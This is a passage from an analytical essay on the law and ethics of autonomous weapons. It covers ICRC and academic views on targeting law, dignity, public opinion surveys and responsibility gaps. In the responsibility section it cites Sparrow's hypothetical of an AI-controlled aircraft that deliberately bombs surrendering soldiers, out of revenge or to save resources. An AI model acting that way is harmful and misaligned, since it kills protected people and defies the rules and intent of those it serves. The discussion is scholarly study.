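The ICRC deals with this problem by putting the whole legal assessment before activation. It treats each strike as an attack that begins when a person switches the weapon on. It reasons that people must make the legal assessments, and that activation is their last chance because no one intervenes afterwards. It cites as a precedent the CCW's protocol on mines, which applies several rules that usually govern attacks when soldiers lay the mine.

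Sari thinks this leaves the ICRC with an awkward choice. If people must complete every legal assessment before activation, and cannot pick out the individual target by then, no autonomous weapon is lawful. The ICRC does not believe that, since it wants to ban only some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. But if a machine may complete the verification, the ICRC has to give up its claim that people can never delegate a legal assessment.

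The ICRC allows machines to carry out technical tasks. Sari replies that these are hard to separate from legal ones. A munition that compares a signal with its library is performing a technical task, but it is also carrying out part of the verification that Article 57 requires. The Protocol's rules on doubt raise the same difficulty, because an attacker who is unsure whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Sari argues that a machine could follow this rule by holding its fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level. People would still have to decide whether that level was reasonable.

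The ICRC's position may be easier to defend than Sari suggests. Suppose a crew have good evidence that every radar of a certain type in a stretch of desert belongs to the enemy's air defences. That evidence applies to whichever radar the Harpy finds, even though the crew don't know which one it will be. General knowledge can cover an individual case if the area is small enough and little is likely to change. This is roughly why the ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, in places without civilians.

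The defence does not work in a town, where there are too many possible exceptions. The Sarajevo judgment is a warning against using the character of an area as a substitute for evidence about the target. Even in the desert, the crew depend on the munition to recognise the right kind of radar. A lawful attack requires that recognition, even if the task is called "technical".

Despite this dispute, the two sides partly agree. Sari accepts that the words "everything feasible" can require an attacker to involve people. Other things being equal, the attacker must do so if people could verify the target more reliably than the machine and involving them is practicable. The ICRC similarly argues that using an autonomous weapon is no excuse for omitting a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. The law may require a commander to choose an available weapon that lets someone warn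 civilians or stop the strike.

Existing law can require a person to decide in particular circumstances, even if there is no general rule that a person always must. Sari and the ICRC disagree about cases where involving a person would be a serious military disadvantage. Sari would let an attacker delegate all four elements if waiting for a human check would mean losing the opportunity to attack, provided that the machine could verify targets well enough and the military benefit outweighed the likely humanitarian harm. The ICRC would still require people to determine whether the attack was lawful, however good the machine was.

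### Policing

International human rights law sets stricter rules for the police, and for soldiers doing police work. In war, soldiers may generally attack enemy combatants because they are combatants, even if they pose no immediate threat. Police officers may not shoot anyone merely for belonging to a group. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty on the subject, prohibits arbitrary killing. The UN's 1990 principles on police use of firearms allow officers to shoot with intent to kill only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. Officers should normally give a warning first, and should not shoot if less extreme means would be enough.

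These rules make it much harder to decide in advance whether force will be lawful. A Harpy's crew can decide before launch that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives, but a police force cannot write a target profile for people whom it will always be lawful to kill, because even a person holding a gun may be about to put it down. Whether an officer may shoot depends on what the person is doing at the time and on what else might stop them.

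One could extend Jensen's reasoning to argue that a machine might someday do this analysis too, but it would have to judge the threat and the alternatives on the spot, with almost none of the legal work done beforehand. For weapons that target people, the case for requiring a human decision is therefore much stronger in policing than in war. An automatic system that brings down small drones over an airport would raise fewer problems, although its operators would still have to consider who might be underneath.

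The ICRC notes that law enforcement also takes place during armed conflicts. A soldier at a checkpoint may have to control a crowd in the morning and repel an armed attack in the afternoon. An autonomous gun that kept the same target profile all day could be lawful to use against the attackers but unlawful to use against the crowd.

### Ignorance and the handover

People can break most of these rules without using autonomous weapons. The troops who shelled Dubrovnik's Old Town used ordinary weapons. A commander who relies on an outdated target list can violate the duty to verify targets even when using piloted aircraft.

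The ICRC compares autonomous weapons with precision-guided bombs, which are not autonomous weapons under its definition. The user needs to know whether the bomb steers by GPS or by laser, because the enemy can fake GPS signals or hide the target behind smoke. Without that knowledge, the user cannot properly judge whether the attack is lawful, even though a person has chosen the target.

The ICRC considers an autonomous weapon indiscriminate by nature if its user can't understand or predict its behaviour, and likens using one to firing blind. The legal fault is that nobody can direct the weapon or limit its effects, which could equally be true of a crude rocket. Machine learning may make it more common for users not to understand or predict what their weapons will do, but handing the use of force to a machine is not what makes the attack unlawful.

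The inability to call off an attack is not new either. Jensen quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who observe that this has been a feature of projectiles since people first threw rocks. But a rock lands within seconds, and the Harpy NG, a newer version of the Harpy, can stay in the air for up to nine hours. Civilians can arrive in that time, so the crew's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer the weapon searches.

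Handing the use of force to a machine adds a problem that better training or more careful planning cannot entirely remove. Between activation and impact, no person considers the particular target and its surroundings, so only the machine can make any remaining checks. This may matter very little over an empty sea, where a person watching would probably have nothing to add. In a town, however, a Harpy could correctly identify and destroy an enemy radar and also kill the family living next door. A person who had seen the house might have called off the attack.

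## Is it wrong in itself to let a machine decide to kill?

Suppose an autonomous weapon attacked only enemy fighters, recognised every surrender and never caused excessive civilian harm. Most of the legal objections would disappear, because the weapon would comply with the rules on targeting. Several philosophers and lawyers would still object, because they think it is wrong for a machine to decide whether a particular person dies, however well it chooses.

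If they are right, handing the use of force to machines is a moral problem in itself. But they give different reasons, and those reasons do not all rule out the same weapons.

### Death without deliberation

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) bases his case against these weapons on the rights to life and due process. He sees due process as essentially a right to have other people consider whether the rules fit one's case, so a court that replaced its judges with a program would deny that right even if the program made fewer mistakes. He thinks killing in war calls for the same kind of judgement.

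1. A killing is arbitrary unless someone with the authority to use lethal force has considered whether it is justified.
2. Only a human being can do this, because it involves interpreting rules, weighing lives and answering for the result.
3. When an autonomous weapon selects and attacks a person, no human being has considered that killing.
4. The killing is therefore arbitrary, even if the target was lawful.

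Asaro concludes that states and soldiers have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a person has judged the attack legitimate "in each and every case". The person must also have enough time, training and information to make a real decision. If software could tell civilians from combatants better than any soldier, he would have it advise the soldier. This is a good answer where a soldier is there to take the advice, but it doesn't work for an uncrewed submarine that must stay silent to avoid detection.

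Heyns reached a similar conclusion in his 2013 report to the UN. He believed that a human being somewhere has to take the decision to kill and "internalize" the loss of each life. When he presented the report, he called war without reflection "mechanical slaughter", according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. He also argued that if it is inherently wrong for machines to decide whom to kill, no other consideration can justify using them, even proof that they would save lives on average.

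People often express this objection in terms of dignity, the worth everyone has simply as a person. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) explains the idea behind it, which is that how someone is killed, including how the decision was made, matters as well as whether they are killed.

However, due process is a poor guide to war, because an enemy soldier, unlike a defendant, has no right to a hearing before someone shoots at him. Asaro's comparison then supports only a weaker requirement that somebody think about the killing, and it is hard to say how specific that thinking must be. A commander who sends out a weapon to look for enemy fighters has thought about killing them as a group. That might satisfy Heyns's "human being somewhere", but it would not satisfy Asaro. As *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* observes, some arguments of this type support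 particularly restrictive readings of "meaningful human control", the campaigners' term for what people must keep.

Heyns's claim that the question is overriding is also hard to accept. Civilians have dignity too, and if a machine would kill fewer of them, a civilian could fairly ask why she should face more danger so that a person can deliberate about whether to kill an enemy soldier. Heyns may have had good reason to doubt that machines would save lives, but his argument is meant to hold even if they do.

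### Respect between enemies

In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Sparrow concedes that autonomous weapons might reliably distinguish lawful targets in some settings, such as attacks on ships, tanks or aircraft within a defined area. He asks why many people would still find these weapons disturbing.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that the rules of war rest on respect for persons. In his view, whatever one person intentionally does to another, even killing him, must be "aimed at him as a subject". A soldier who shoots an enemy for being a combatant still recognises him as someone who would have a right not to be shot if he were a civilian.

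1. Killing an enemy is permissible only if it is compatible with respect for his humanity.
2. Respect requires a relationship in which the killer takes account of what makes the other person a legitimate target.
3. Nobody has this relationship with the victim of an autonomous weapon, because nobody decides that this person should die.
4. So the killing is impermissible, however accurate the weapon.

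Sparrow then raises a serious objection to step 3, which treats the robot as the killer. One could equally regard the robot as a tool and the officer who launches it as the killer. She doesn't know whom it will kill, but an officer who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates probably doesn't know who is there either. If the missile officer can have the right relationship with the people she kills, it is unclear why the officer who launches the robot can't.

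Sparrow therefore falls back on the argument that what counts as respectful treatment is partly a matter of convention. Most people think mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime because it expresses contempt, even though the dead man feels nothing. Societies may disagree about what counts as mutilation, but the duty to respect the dead is much less open to revision. Similarly, if people widely understand sending a robot to kill someone as denying the value of his life, then sending one does express disrespect. Sparrow thinks public hostility to autonomous weapons shows that people do understand it this way. On this view, the officer does have a relationship, though a disrespectful one, with the people her weapon kills.

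This version of the argument no longer depends on whether the robot is a killer or a tool. But unlike most moral arguments, it depends heavily on public opinion. It would have little force in a society that saw nothing insulting about being attacked by a robot.

Sparrow's argument also covers fewer weapons than the ICRC's definition. He calls a weapon autonomous only if it is complex enough to leave some uncertainty about what it will attack and why, even when it works perfectly. He adopts this condition partly to exclude guns like the Phalanx.

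### Killing for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, offer two objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, so a machine that follows rules will sometimes get a moral question wrong. The second applies even to a machine that always does what a good person would do. They argue that whoever takes a life should do so for the right reasons, and that a machine cannot act for moral reasons. Sending a machine to kill is therefore wrong to some extent, at least if a person who would act for the right reasons could go instead.

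They support this with the case of a racist who longs to murder members of a certain ethnic group. When his country goes to war against that group for a just cause, he enlists and kills only enemy combatants, always within the rules. Many people would still be uneasy about sending him. If his motives matter even when his conduct is faultless, the machine's lack of moral motives might matter too.

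The comparison is less persuasive than it looks, because people may be disturbed by the racist's hatred, which a machine does not have. A closer parallel would be a bored conscript who shoots at lawful targets because a sergeant has told him to, and who has no particular view about why they should die. It would be better if he did, but it is difficult to see how his boredom adds to the wrong done to the people he shoots.

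People don't object that an artillery shell has no reasons, because the reasons that matter are those of whoever fired it. If an autonomous weapon is also a tool, the reasons that matter are its user's. The objection therefore requires a machine that is enough of an agent for its lack of reasons to matter, yet still unable to have reasons.

### The soldier who does not shoot

In an essay on his time in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell describes seeing an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot, partly because a man holding up his trousers was so visibly a fellow creature. (He admitted that he was also a poor shot.)

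Alexander Leveringhaus, in a 2016 book on the ethics of autonomous weapons, argues that human control is worth keeping because a person who may lawfully kill can still decide not to, out of pity or for some other reason. A machine attacks whatever fits its target profile. If it is valuable for someone to be able to refrain, an autonomous weapon removes something valuable even when all its attacks are lawful. *Programmed to Obey* drew on a similar idea to argue that the law leaves room for restraint, but Leveringhaus's argument is moral and doesn't depend on any legal rule.

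The argument is easier to accept than the other three because it doesn't depend on every victim suffering an additional wrong. Most people who die in an attack would also have died if a human had been in charge, but some would not have.

An engineer might reply that designers could build mercy into machines, for instance by programming them not to fire at anyone running away. This would spare some of the people a soldier would have spared, but only in situations the designers had foreseen, which probably would not include the one with the trousers.

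A more serious problem is that soldiers who are free to show mercy are also free to be cruel. Heyns also valued the "grace and compassion" of soldiers, but he admitted that they bring a capacity for depravity to war. Anyone who counts possible mercy in favour of human control must also count possible cruelty against it. The argument would then depend on which is more common, and so become one about whether machines would save lives. Someone could insist that the freedom to refrain from killing matters however people use it, but that would be hard to defend to the victims of a massacre.

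### Older weapons

Armies have long killed people whom nobody considered individually, which is a difficulty for all these arguments. When a gun crew shells a wood where enemy soldiers are hiding, the crew don't know how many soldiers there are, and nobody has deliberated about any one of them. The gunners are too far away to see individual soldiers, and they may hate the enemy or be thinking about something else. Yet few people think that shelling enemy troops is wrong in itself. If it isn't, then the lack of attention to the individual can't by itself be what makes autonomous weapons wrong.

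One response is to condemn the older weapons too. Sparrow notes that people are often uneasy about anonymous killing at long range, especially with landmines and improvised bombs, so the comparison may count against those weapons rather than in favour of autonomous ones. This position is consistent, but it would condemn much of the way armies have fought for over a century. Handing the decision to machines would also become just one instance of a wider wrong, killing people without looking at them.

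Another response is that the gunners' case differs from that of autonomous weapons in a relevant way. The ICRC points out that a person who fires a remote-controlled weapon chooses a specific target, place and time, while the user of an autonomous weapon does not. This difference matters for the law, but it is less obvious that it matters for dignity. The gunners chose to fire on a wood without choosing the men in it. If dignity requires someone to consider the person who will die, that isn't enough. But if it is enough, it's hard to see why choosing the enemy fighters in a small area for the next ten minutes would not be.

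Landmines are the most difficult case, because a soldier who lays a mine chooses neither the victim nor when it explodes. Asaro accepts that mines are precursors of autonomous weapons, and Heyns held that mines were banned partly because it is wrong to give machines power over life and death. If Heyns was right, states already accepted the moral argument when they banned mines.

The history of the landmine ban gives only limited support to the dignity argument. The ICRC puts more emphasis on the harm the mines did. They struck indiscriminately and could stay active indefinitely, so they went on injuring civilians after their users had lost control of them. The scope of the 1997 ban also suggests that the lack of human deliberation was not the main concern. It covers anti-personnel mines but not mines designed to be set off by vehicles, which can kill a lorry driver with equally little deliberation.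 A defender of the dignity argument could reply that those mines target the lorry and not the driver, but that distinction makes little difference to the driver.

Sparrow suggests another possible difference. A shell or a mine passes on its user's intention in a simple way, but the more complex a machine's choices are, the harder it is to believe that it is only carrying out someone's intention. This would separate a sophisticated autonomous weapon from a mine only by degree, and the Harpy seems closer to the mine. Sparrow also suspected that at least some of the autonomous weapons then in early development would have no agency at all.

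The comparison with older weapons shows that anyone who thinks killing is always wrong when nobody has considered the individual victim must also reject artillery. People who accept artillery can still think that such killing is worse, other things being equal, and that armies should be reluctant to do more of it.

### Whose dignity?

Some critics doubt that dignity explains what is wrong with letting a machine decide to kill. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher argued in 2016 that an autonomous weapon need not be more of an affront to the people under attack than a crewed bomber, because they face the same terror and injuries. If dignity belongs to individuals, an offence against it should make some difference to the individual.

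This reasoning seems hasty. Most people think soldiers wrong a dead man when they mutilate his body, even though he doesn't notice. But Birnbacher is right that defenders of the argument have to explain what the additional offence is.

Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, accepts that autonomous weapons offend against dignity in several senses, but finds that other weapons and technologies do so too. Because the term "dignity" is also ambiguous, she advises opponents of the weapons to use several kinds of argument rather than rely on dignity alone.

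Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, give nearly the opposite advice, to put dignity first. Campaigners have often argued that machines cannot tell civilians from combatants. Rosert and Sauer worry that this argument will weaken if the machines improve, whereas an objection based on dignity would not. They are right that the dignity objection would last longer, but it is useful only if it is sound, and the comparison with older weapons raises doubts about that.

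Another argument concerns how autonomous weapons affect the people who use them. *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that these weapons dehumanise both those who die and those who kill, because killing becomes a matter of routine and authorisation, and moral restraint wears away. This argument avoids Birnbacher's objection, because the users could suffer this damage even if the victims noticed no difference. However, it is a claim about effects. Researchers could in principle test it by comparing operators of different weapons, and an army might find ways to prevent the damage.

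Heyns makes a historical argument of this kind. He says that after the two world wars, leaders who had personally taken the central military decisions resolved to prevent another such war and founded the United Nations. He takes this as evidence of what can happen when people have to live with their decisions to kill. But people made such decisions throughout both wars, and tens of millions died before leaders resolved to prevent another.

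### The Martens Clause

A moral objection doesn't normally make a weapon illegal, but the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war, might link the two. The clause first appeared in the Hague Conventions of 1899. Under the version in Additional Protocol I, civilians and combatants in cases that treaties do not cover remain protected by established custom, the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience". The ICRC also regards the clause as customary law.

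Lawyers disagree about whether the Martens Clause is a binding standard or an ethical guideline. If it is binding, a weapon that offends the public conscience is unlawful even if no treaty mentions it. Heyns seems to have taken this view, calling the clause a binding rule that prohibits such weapons. If it is a guideline, it serves as a reminder to states to consider humanity when they interpret the law or write new rules. The ICRC reports this disagreement without settling it, but holds that under the clause no one can assume a weapon is permitted merely because no treaty forbids it.

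The clause's reference to cases that treaties do not cover is a further problem for the strong reading. A state could argue that the existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions already cover autonomous weapons, so there is no gap for the clause to fill. Opponents could answer that there is a gap, because those rules do not cover whether a machine may select a person to kill. This is partly the same dispute as whether existing law requires a human decision.

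The weaker reading has more historical support. According to the ICRC, ideas about humanity and conscience have repeatedly led states to negotiate new treaties. In 1995 states agreed to ban blinding laser weapons after the ICRC appealed to the "conscience of humanity", and the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines followed a campaign that publicised the injuries. These precedents show that moral revulsion can change the law, but not that it can replace a treaty.

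Earlier weapons bans also concern the harm that weapons do to people's bodies. The ICRC acknowledges that the moral concerns about autonomous weapons are unusual because they are about the process of killing as well as its results. Campaigners against mines could bring survivors to meet diplomats, but it is harder to show anyone the indignity in how a decision to kill was made.

On either reading, someone has to find out what the public conscience requires. The ICRC warns that this is not necessarily the same as public opinion. It also counts government statements and the work of doctors, veterans, religious leaders and scientists as expressions of conscience. By 2018, more than 30 states had raised ethical concerns about delegating life-and-death decisions or said the clause was important in this context. Still, polls are the most direct evidence of what large numbers of people think.

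### What people object to

In a 2011 study by Moon, Danielson and Van der Loos, cited by the ICRC, 81 per cent of respondents opposed autonomous weapons and 10 per cent favoured them. For remote-controlled drones, 53 per cent were opposed and 35 per cent in favour. The difference suggests that people objected to more than robotic weapons in general. But respondents gave a mixture of reasons. They wanted to keep people responsible, doubted that the technology would work and thought humans should always make life-or-death decisions. Only the last of these is clearly an objection to handing the decision to a machine.

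In 2015 the Open Roboethics Initiative surveyed 1,000 people from 49 countries. Two-thirds wanted to ban all types of autonomous weapon, and 71 per cent would rather their own armed forces used remote-controlled weapons instead. Asked which they would rather be attacked by, 60 per cent chose the remote-controlled weapon. This is slight evidence against Birnbacher, since many people apparently think the choice of weapon makes a difference to the victim. But they may have chosen remote control only because they expected a human operator to make fewer mistakes.

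In a larger Ipsos poll of 11,500 people in 25 countries in 2017, 56 per cent opposed autonomous weapons and 24 per cent supported them. Opposition ranged from 31 per cent in India to 69 per cent in Russia, and was 36 per cent in China.

None of these polls measures how firm the opposition is. Michael Horowitz tested this in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). He ran two survey experiments in the United States, varying what people learned about the circumstances before they gave their opinions. Respondents were significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so. They were also much more willing to use the weapons if that would protect American troops. Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on context, and warned against confident claims about the public conscience.

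This doesn't show why people oppose autonomous weapons. People who expect accidents should change their views when the weapons improve, but better performance should matter less to those who think it is wrong for a machine to kill. To tell these reasons apart, researchers have to hold the results of an attack constant or ask about the risk of error separately.

A 2017 master's thesis by Ilse Verdiesen at Delft University of Technology, which the ICRC also cites, compared reactions to autonomous weapons and human-operated drones when the consequences were the same. She surveyed members of the American public and military and civilian staff of the Dutch defence ministry. Lack of respect for human dignity was one of the main objections to the autonomous weapons, and it concerned soldiers and the public about equally. Because the consequences were the same, this is better evidence of a moral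 objection than an ordinary poll. However, the Dutch staff considered the two kinds of weapon equally fair, which complicates the result somewhat.

In 2022, Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka published a survey experiment designed to separate moral aversion to autonomous weapons from fear of error. More recent work by Horowitz and Sarah Maxey suggests that both exist. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) summarises that work as finding that some people are morally convinced that humans should make life-or-death decisions, while other people's opposition depends on the outcomes they expect.

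Jungherr and colleagues asked whether moral objections to autonomous weapons affect what people think of military AI more broadly. In January 2026, Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people for them, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents used a seven-point scale to rate how appropriate they found six uses of AI, which varied in whether they involved lethal force and how much they left to the machine.

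| How much the AI does | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Supports decisions | Analyses satellite images to find enemy supply routes | Identifies potential targets for air strikes |
| Works with a person in the loop | Recommends safe evacuation routes | Suggests ways to attack during combat |
| Acts alone | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units |

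In all nine countries, support was lowest for the lethal system that acts alone. Taking the person out of the loop reduced support more for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones. So people seem to care about handing decisions to machines when lives are at stake. But they were not overwhelmingly opposed to the lethal system that acts alone, since its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89.

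To measure opposition on principle, the survey also asked people whether they agreed with statements such as that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. This opposition had almost no relationship with support for the six uses taken together. It did predict lower support for the autonomous lethal system, but the belief that AI benefits society predicted higher support for that system about four times as strongly. Jungherr and colleagues had not planned this last analysis, so it deserves a little less weight than their main results.

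These results may understate the moral objection. The question described a "defense system" that destroys enemy "units", which might have made respondents think of something like a missile shield. Jungherr and colleagues acknowledge that a question about an offensive weapon would probably have drawn more opposition on principle. The 2017 poll asked a different question, so comparing it with these results doesn't show that people have come to accept autonomous weapons.

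### What a survey can show

Some of the moral and legal arguments rely on claims about what people believe, which surveys can test. But majorities have approved of some terrible things in wartime, so no survey can establish that a killing is wrong.

Opposition that changes with circumstances can still be moral. Most people think lying is wrong but would lie to save a friend's life. Someone could likewise think it wrong for a machine to kill but accept it to save soldiers from an ambush. The finding does count against the idea that the public regards autonomous weapons as unacceptable in all circumstances. This makes it awkward to base a total ban on public conscience, as the strong reading of the Martens Clause does, when people make exceptions for their own troops.

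The surveys matter more directly for Sparrow, because he holds that shared understandings partly determine what counts as respect. They give him some support, since people in every country surveyed in 2026 distinguished between a machine that helps soldiers to kill and one that kills by itself. But people can disapprove of a weapon without seeing it as an insult to those it kills, and most of the polls didn't cover whether they saw it that way. It is also unclear whose understanding counts. In the 2017 poll, Russians were more than twice as likely as Indians to oppose autonomous weapons. If a country that saw nothing wrong with these weapons used them against soldiers from a country that found them degrading, Sparrow would need to explain which country's view decided whether the attack was disrespectful.

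## Does the handover leave no one responsible?

When soldiers kill civilians unlawfully, someone can usually be put on trial, at least in principle. An autonomous weapon might kill the same civilians without anyone intending it or being careless. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, meaning a harm that someone ought to answer for but that no one can fairly be held responsible for. If handing force to machines regularly produces such gaps, that is a reason to object to it even if the machines kill no more civilians than soldiers do.

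### Whom to put on trial

The best-known version of the argument is in Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI hasn't malfunctioned or mistaken them for fighters. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or perhaps it wants revenge for other robots. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot who did this with a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom they should charge when an AI does it.

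His premise is that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. He says that killing people when no one can answer for their deaths treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they did it. Responsibility also matters for a practical reason, because courts can't prosecute war crimes without culprits. He accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to a weapon for which this is the typical outcome.

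Sparrow then considers who might be held responsible. Programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but if they warned the buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the buyers take on the risk. And the more a weapon learns from experience, the less its behaviour reflects the original program. He compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

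The commander seems a better candidate. An officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, and Sparrow accepts that the same may hold for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But he thinks it would be unfair to punish the officer for the choices of a weapon that really selects its own targets, because her orders influence what it does without determining it.

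The remaining candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that holding someone responsible makes sense only if they could be punished, and that punishment must involve suffering. A robot whose suffering mattered to us would morally be a person, and sending it to be destroyed would be no better than sending a soldier. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defends the minority view that future military robots could be blameworthy, but it concerns machines far more sophisticated than cruise missiles.

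Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but too immature to answer for what they do. The comparison doesn't help him much, because most people would blame a warlord if a twelve-year-old he had armed killed civilians, and would probably blame him more because he had used a child.

Sparrow's conclusion is also narrower than it sounds. He says that the weapons in service when he wrote were like other long-range weapons that may go astray, and raised no ethical questions of their own. By then, the Harpy had been selecting radars as targets for more than a decade. So even on Sparrow's account, handing over the use of force does not by itself create a responsibility gap.

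### The lift on the 34th floor

Three years before Sparrow, Matthias (2004) described the problem in *The responsibility gap*, an article that is hardly about weapons. Sparrow doesn't cite it, so the two may have reached the idea independently.

Matthias begins with the ordinary rule for machines, which assigns responsibility to whoever had control. The manufacturer supplies a manual that explains what the machine will do. As long as the machine does that, the operator is responsible, because they knew what to expect and could have acted differently. If you burn your house down with a candle, you are at fault, but if the candle explodes, the maker is.

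Machines that learn while in use upset this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. Such a machine learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of how it works rather than faults somebody should have fixed. No one could have found the error by reading the program either, because a neural network does not store what it has learned as a list of rules.

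Matthias mentions missile targeting systems only in passing. He attributes the responsibility gap to learning, so it can appear wherever people rely on machines that learn, even ones that use no force, such as the lift. A Harpy works from a fixed library of signals, so its users hand over the choice of target without creating the gap he describes.

### An ambulance on the road

Sparrow's vengeful aircraft is a long way from any real weapon. A more ordinary case shows better what the law can and can't do.

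Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to search a stretch of road for enemy troop carriers. The weapon has passed its legal review, and she knows that in tests it mistook another vehicle for a troop carrier about once in a thousand encounters. Recent intelligence shows no civilian or medical traffic on the road. Then an armoured ambulance comes to collect a wounded man. It has the same chassis as the troop carriers, and mud covers its red cross. The munition destroys it and kills the crew.

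A prosecutor would probably look first at intent. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against medical transport displaying the protective emblem. It generally requires that the accused meant to cause the result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. This commander meant to hit troop carriers, and knowing there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of error is far from knowing that an error will happen. The charge might succeed if she had sent the munition down a road she knew only ambulances used.

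Some courts have accepted less than intent. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk without good reason, was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, although judges at the International Criminal Court have generally read their own statute as excluding it. The commander wasn't reckless, because the risk she knew about was small and she had checked the road. She would have been if she had ignored a report of a field hospital nearby. Military law in some countries also punishes negligence, as American law does under dereliction of duty, but she wasn't negligent either.

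Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine doesn't cover what an autonomous munition does, because a munition can't form the intent that a crime requires. It also can't be punished, since it is destroyed in the attack. The doctrine could still apply to the commander's superior if the commander herself had committed a crime and he had let it pass.

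The families of the crew might sue the manufacturer. They would have to show that the weapon was defective, but it performed exactly as its makers had said it would. Even if it had been defective, a court might dismiss the case. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Some of the families sued the United States and companies involved in building the ship's Aegis combat system, but an American appeals court dismissed the case in 1992 because the law did not allow such claims over combat activities. American contractors also have a defence if they followed precise specifications that the government had approved and warned it of the dangers they knew about.

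The strike is easiest to connect with the state. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and Additional Protocol I requires it to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it, so nobody has to find a guilty individual. But there must be a violation, and if the commander took every feasible precaution, her government can argue that the strike was a mistake and broke no rule. The families also have nowhere obvious to take a claim. Normally their own government would have to bring it, and the International Court of Justice confirmed in 2012 that states are immune in each other's courts, even over grave wartime abuses. In the airliner case, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the Iranian victims' families without accepting legal liability.

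So probably no one is liable for the strike on the ambulance, partly because no one did anything wrong. If a pilot had made the same honest mistake about a muddy vehicle, the families would have faced nearly all the same obstacles.

### Answering for a risk

Himmelreich (2019) argues in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* that a commander like this one can still be responsible for something. He grants that people are responsible only for what they control, and that she doesn't control which vehicle the munition hits. But she does control whether anyone faces the risk of a wrong strike, because that risk arises only if she gives the order.

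Himmelreich illustrates this with a killer who has two victims at his mercy and starts a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer has no control over which victim dies, yet he is plainly responsible for the death. Since the commander has no such wicked intentions, Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers to fetch an injured climber, knowing the attempt is dangerous. The climber and one ranger die. The leader may not deserve blame, but must explain the decision and perhaps apologise. If the decision was negligent or reckless, the leader deserves blame as well.

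The officer who sent the munition would likewise have to explain to the families why she accepted a one-in-a-thousand risk on that road. This largely meets Sparrow's demand that somebody answer for the deaths and give reasons. It doesn't identify anyone to try for war crimes, but a trial is appropriate only if somebody has committed a crime.

This reply is weaker if the commander does not know the risk. If the weapon keeps learning after testing, the error rate she was given may be out of date when she launches it. Even then, somebody chose to field a weapon whose error rate nobody knew. That choice will often be a fault in itself, though the fault may lie with whoever approved the weapon rather than with the commander who used it.

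In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) deny that there are any responsibility gaps. They argue that either a harm is blameless, or designers, manufacturers, regulators and the like deserve indirect blame for it. The important question, in their view, is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

### "No killer robots, just us"

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, objects to the idea of a machine that makes real decisions but can't be responsible for them. If the weapon is a moral agent, it bears its share of the responsibility, and people will have to consider its rights. If it isn't, responsibility falls on the people who built and used it, to the extent that they knew or should have known what might happen. If none of them could have known, a death it causes is an accident, like one caused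 by an unforeseeable fault in any other weapon.

Robillard concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". He compares the weapon's software to an office full of workers. An organisation can carry out its procedures through either, and he thinks the choice makes no moral difference.

This seems right about the weapons that exist. It is less certain for future ones, because agency probably comes in degrees, as it does in children. A reader's comment on Robillard's article also raised a practical difficulty. Even if responsibility lies with people, a court still has to determine which people. If two hundred engineers, testers, planners and officers contributed to the strike on the ambulance, each person's share of responsibility might be too small to act on.

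Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, challenges those who worry about such gaps to explain when they occur and why they are so bad, but does not rule them out. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap has to trouble someone to count as one, just as a calamity does. This looks mainly like a dispute about what "gap" means. The ambulance crew's families would want an explanation, compensation and some assurance that it won't happen again. An army could give them all three without settling whether there had been a gap.

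### Making the state pay

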